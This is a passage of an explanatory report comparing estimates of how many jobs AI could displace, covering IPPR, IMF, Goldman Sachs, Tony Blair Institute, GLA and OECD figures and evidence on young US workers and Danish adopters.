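Two jobs with the same exposure score can fare quite differently, because the share of a job's tasks that AI can do may matter less than which tasks they are. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries, as described in King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Adverts fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations with many exposed tasks, but wages rose where AI took over the routine parts of a job and fell where it took over the specialised parts.

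### Evidence from the US and Denmark

The strongest evidence of an effect on young workers comes from the US. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations mainly by exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. The 13 per cent in an earlier version of the paper came from a different calculation. The declines came mostly from firms hiring fewer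 young people, not dismissing more of them, and were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Over the same period, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of widespread displacement. In this sample, high exposure scores were associated with fewer jobs for one age group and more for others, so the scores alone could not have predicted how many jobs would be lost.

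They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys.

Denmark offers a more direct test because researchers there know who has adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. A later version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers saw benefits. Yet it found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after adoption. The result held for early adopters, intensive users and people in early-career jobs.

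So even widespread adoption does not necessarily reduce work quickly. But the study covers chatbots and is weaker evidence about agents that carry out whole tasks. Denmark's labour market may also differ from Britain's.

Figures on firms that spend heavily on AI are more encouraging. Serôdio cites research on 21,600 US firms in which the heaviest adopters increased their headcount by about 10 per cent compared with firms that had not adopted AI. Growing companies may have more money to spend on AI, so this does not show that AI created the jobs.

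### Could interest rates explain the fall in hiring?

According to the UK government, the Yale Budget Lab, an American research centre, examined 33 months of US data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions. It also found that the share of workers in occupations exposed to AI had stayed stable.

They argue that higher interest rates may explain the weak hiring better than AI does. Monetary policy began to tighten in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Higher borrowing costs hit information, finance and professional services especially hard, and these industries also employ many people in occupations exposed to AI. In a study that compares exposed and less exposed jobs, the effect of interest rates could therefore look like the effect of AI.

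Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap remains when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It is also not obvious why higher rates would hurt young workers so much more than their older colleagues, or do the most damage where people use AI for automation. These are good reasons to doubt that interest rates explain the whole gap in the US, but they apply less well to the British job adverts, which fell and then recovered.

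### The government's assessment

The UK government reviewed much of this evidence in January 2026 and concluded that hiring seemed to be falling faster in exposed occupations, but that the studies did not establish AI as the cause. It gave the example of computer programming, where the number of 16- to 24-year-olds in work fell by 44 per cent in 2024, which looks like an effect of AI. Jobs were also lost where exposure is low. Hospitality accounted for 53 per cent of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

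The government wrote that exposure indices "have not been extensively validated against real-world outcomes" and are indicative rather than precise. The remark follows a description of the IMF's index, which uses a different method from IPPR's, but it applies at least as well to IPPR's scores. Jung and Desikan never tested their scores against later changes in employment, and in March 2024 there was little data for such a test.

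The government has since set up the AI Economics Institute to fill some of the gaps. In its prospectus, the institute wrote that evidence of AI's effect on productivity in firms or the wider economy "remains limited" (AI Economics Institute, 2026). Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, told Parliament on 30 November that the institute would receive another £23 million. He said the government was monitoring both job creation and displacement, but gave no estimate of either (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026).

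## How does the figure compare with other estimates?

IPPR's worst case of 7.9 million lost jobs is far above other estimates of how many workers AI could displace. The estimates are much closer on how much working time AI could save, and differ mainly on how much of that time employers would turn into job cuts. Several well-known figures measure only how much work AI could affect, not job losses.

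Two months before IPPR's report, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Gen-AI*, in which Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Dwan-O'Reilly and the Greater London Authority (GLA), the capital's regional government, gives a more recent UK figure of 38 per cent of workers exposed to generative AI.

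Other estimates of displacement are lower than IPPR's. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) puts the number of UK jobs displaced at 1 to 3 million. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market* (July 2026), the bank's economist Joseph Briggs expects about 9 per cent of American workers to have to change jobs.

| Estimate | Date | Place | Technology | What it measures | Time horizon | Are new jobs counted? |
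|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPR, full displacement: 7.9 million | March 2024 | UK | Generative AI connected to company data and software | Jobs lost if all the time saved becomes job cuts | None | No |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, IMF: 60% | January 2024 | Advanced economies | AI in general | Workers in occupations with above-median exposure | None | No |
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs: 300 million | March 2023 | World | Generative AI | Work AI could do, expressed as full-time jobs | None | No |
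| Goldman Sachs: about 9% | Mid-2026 | US | Generative AI | Workers who have to leave their current job | Ten years | Not in the 9%, but expected to absorb those workers |
| Tony Blair Institute: 1 to 3 million | November 2024 | UK | AI, including AI-enabled machines | Jobs displaced | Gradual, over decades | Only in its unemployment figures |
| Dwan-O'Reilly, GLA: 38% | April 2026 | UK | Generative AI as of early 2025 | Workers in jobs where AI could automate a share of the tasks | None | No |
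| OECD, cited by the UK government: 0.4 to 1.2 points a year | June 2025 | UK | AI | Extra growth in labour productivity | Ten years | Not a jobs figure |

### The IMF's 60 per cent

Cazzaniga and colleagues started from an existing index that compares ten uses of AI with 52 human abilities. An occupation scores higher the more it relies on abilities that AI shares, with each ability weighted by its importance and complexity in the job. They called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median.

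The index ranks occupations against each other and does not measure how many of their tasks AI can do. Because the threshold for high exposure is the median, about half of the occupations would count as highly exposed even if AI were much weaker or stronger. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations is above half in advanced economies because so many people there do office and professional work. In low-income countries it is 26 per cent.

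A second index measures complementarity, which is how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace them, given the job's social and physical setting. Its factors include how critical the job's decisions are and how serious a mistake would be. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed to AI, but clerical workers have low complementarity. Judges have high complementarity because Cazzaniga and colleagues think society is unlikely to let AI give court rulings unsupervised.

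The UK government has published the British results. They show 35 per cent of workers in exposed jobs with high complementarity, 32 per cent in exposed jobs with low complementarity, and 33 per cent in jobs with low exposure. In the average advanced economy the shares are 26, 32 and 42 per cent. The UK is more exposed than average, but all of the difference is in jobs where AI is more likely to help.

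High complementarity does not make a job safe. Workers who cannot use AI may still lose out to those who can, and if each worker produces more, employers may need fewer of them. The index also depends on case-by-case judgements about what society will accept, which could change.

The IMF was still using these measures in 2026. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) put nearly two-thirds of UK workers in exposed occupations, more than half of them in occupations with high complementarity, but took both figures from a 2023 study. Some newer evidence suggests that the distinction between high and low complementarity matters. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an IMF paper from January 2026, links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in exposed occupations with low complementarity, and describes this as worrying for young people.

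IPPR's 59 per cent is close to the IMF's 60 per cent, but probably by coincidence. IPPR counted tasks, weighted by hours, while the IMF counted everyone in a highly exposed occupation. Suppose six workers out of ten are in such occupations and AI can do nothing for the other four. If AI can speed up a tenth of the six workers' tasks, IPPR's measure would be 6 per cent. If it can speed up nine-tenths, IPPR's measure would be 54 per cent. The IMF's measure would be 60 per cent in both cases.

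The two figures also cover different places. The IMF's 60 per cent is an average for advanced economies, and its figure for the UK alone is 67 per cent.

### Why 10.6 million exposed workers are not 10.6 million lost jobs

The IMF's percentages can easily be turned into a headline. The UK has about 33 million workers, so the number in exposed jobs with low complementarity is:

32% × 33 million = 10.6 million people

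That is more than IPPR's worst case, but it counts people in a category. The number of jobs lost would depend on how much time AI saves, how many employers adopt it and what happens to demand. If every employer used AI and demand stayed flat, saving a tenth of these workers' time would eliminate about one million jobs, and saving half would eliminate 5.3 million. The IMF's indices do not provide a basis for choosing either figure.

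Workers can also change jobs. Cazzaniga and colleagues found in British data that more than a third of graduates who left jobs with low complementarity moved to ones with higher complementarity. People without degrees were less likely to do so.

Dwan-O'Reilly used a method published in 2025 by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, and estimated that 38 per cent of UK workers, or about 12.5 million people, are in jobs where generative AI could automate some of the tasks. The IMF's 67 per cent would be 22 million. Dwan-O'Reilly's figure is lower even though it accounts for newer and better AI, so the gap must come from different definitions of exposure.

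In London the share is 46 per cent, or about 2.4 million people, because so many Londoners work in finance, technology and professional services. Only about one in eight of them, just over 300,000 people, are in the most exposed group, mainly in routine administration.

The GLA paper also credits the IMF with a prediction that AI could affect about 70 per cent of UK jobs within five years. Cazzaniga and colleagues gave no timeframe for their exposure figures and wrote that the pace of adoption was hard to predict.

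### Goldman Sachs: from 300 million jobs to 9 per cent of workers

Hatzius and colleagues used O*NET, the same American database as IPPR. They judged that AI could do 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale, and they excluded jobs that are largely physical or outdoors. They then estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could take over. Across all occupations, this came to a quarter of work in the US, about the same in the euro area, and 18 per cent worldwide.

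The 300 million is an amount of work expressed as full-time jobs. Four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one job, even if all four stay employed. To illustrate the possible effect on actual jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace workers only where it could do at least half of the job. AI would then replace 7 per cent of American workers, assist 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected. This cut-off is as arbitrary as the 40 per cent in IPPR's central scenario.

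In March 2026, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) still quoted the 300 million figure, but the bank had also begun to forecast displacement directly. Its *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of the US workforce, or 3 to 14 per cent under other assumptions. The bank raised its estimate to more than 9 per cent in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026).

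Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15 per cent once firms have fully adopted it. In the past, each 1 per cent gain from new technology pushed an extra 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of workers out of their jobs, according to Zhao's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, which summarises Goldman's October 2026 report. Multiplying 15 by 0.6 gives the new figure of 9 per cent.

The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) attributes the increase to a method that counts everyone pushed out of a job, including people who are never recorded as unemployed. A higher estimate of what AI adds to productivity does not explain it, because Goldman had assumed the same 15 per cent in 2025.

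Briggs expects the 15 million workers to find other jobs, although PYMNTS's headline makes the loss sound permanent. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year, and Briggs argues that a 5 per cent increase would be enough. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million in ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less sure. He told the Goldman Sachs podcast that no general law of economics requires new jobs to match the old ones, and he expected a small net loss within five years.

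The effect on unemployment depends on how quickly productivity rises. Goldman found that each 1 per cent gain in productivity raises the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points for up to two years. If the 15 per cent gain is spread evenly over ten years, unemployment rises by about half a point, which is what the bank forecast in 2025. If it all arrives in two years, unemployment rises by more than two points. An even spread may be optimistic, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

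Goldman's figure of 9 per cent would be about 3 million of the UK's 33 million workers. IPPR's central scenario, 4.4 million lost jobs, is 13 per cent, just inside Goldman's range of 3 to 14 per cent. Goldman also looked at 25 occupations that earlier technology hit especially hard, including photo processors, typists and travel agents. Zhao reports that employment in them fell by an average of 25 per cent in five years. IPPR's full-displacement scenario, a loss of 24 per cent, would be roughly the same proportional fall across the whole UK workforce.

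The same calculation can be applied to OECD research cited by the UK government, in which AI adds 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over a decade, or about 4 to 13 per cent in total. With Goldman's ratio of 0.6, that would displace 0.8 to 2.5 million UK workers. The result is uncertain because the ratio comes from past technologies and estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Bellon and colleagues list studies whose estimates range from less than 1 per cent to 35 per cent over a decade, though these use a related measure of efficiency.

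### Why the Tony Blair Institute's figure is so much lower

The Tony Blair Institute's model is the most comparable to IPPR's, because it also converts time saved in the UK into jobs. The institute estimated that full adoption of AI would save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equivalent to the output of 6 million workers. IPPR's figure of 7.9 million is a similar share (24 per cent) of all 33 million UK workers. If the institute had also assumed that employers would turn all of the saving into job cuts, its headline figure would have been 6 million jobs lost.

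The institute instead assumed that firms would shed workers at about the rate they have in the past. That gives 1 to 3 million displaced jobs, so between a sixth and a half of the saved time leads to job cuts. This assumption explains 3 to 5 million of the gap with IPPR's 7.9 million. The remaining 1.9 million comes from the first step, mainly because the institute counts only the private sector.

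The institute also spread the losses over time, with a peak of between 60,000 and 275,000 jobs a year. The UK already loses about 450,000 jobs in an average year. Even at 275,000 a year, it would take 11 years to displace 3 million people.

The institute expects many of them to find other work, because AI would also create demand for new products and services. Its best guess is that AI raises unemployment by no more than the low hundreds of thousands, and that the effect then fades. In IPPR's full-displacement scenario, there is no new work, so all 7.9 million stay out of a job.

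The estimates also differ on economic growth. In the Tony Blair Institute's most likely scenario, AI makes national income 11 per cent higher by 2050, worth more than £300 billion a year. IPPR has a gain of that size only in the scenario where nobody loses a job, and no gain in its worst case. The institute's combination of job losses and growth is more realistic, since firms that save on labour can cut prices, invest or pay out more, and some of that money creates demand elsewhere.

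The institute left out AI with general, human-like abilities because its effects would be so disruptive and because experts then thought it was decades away. It cited forecasters who gave such AI only a 12 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. Progress since 2024 has made leaving it out harder to defend. The institute's low figures for unemployment do not apply if AI can also do most of the new jobs.
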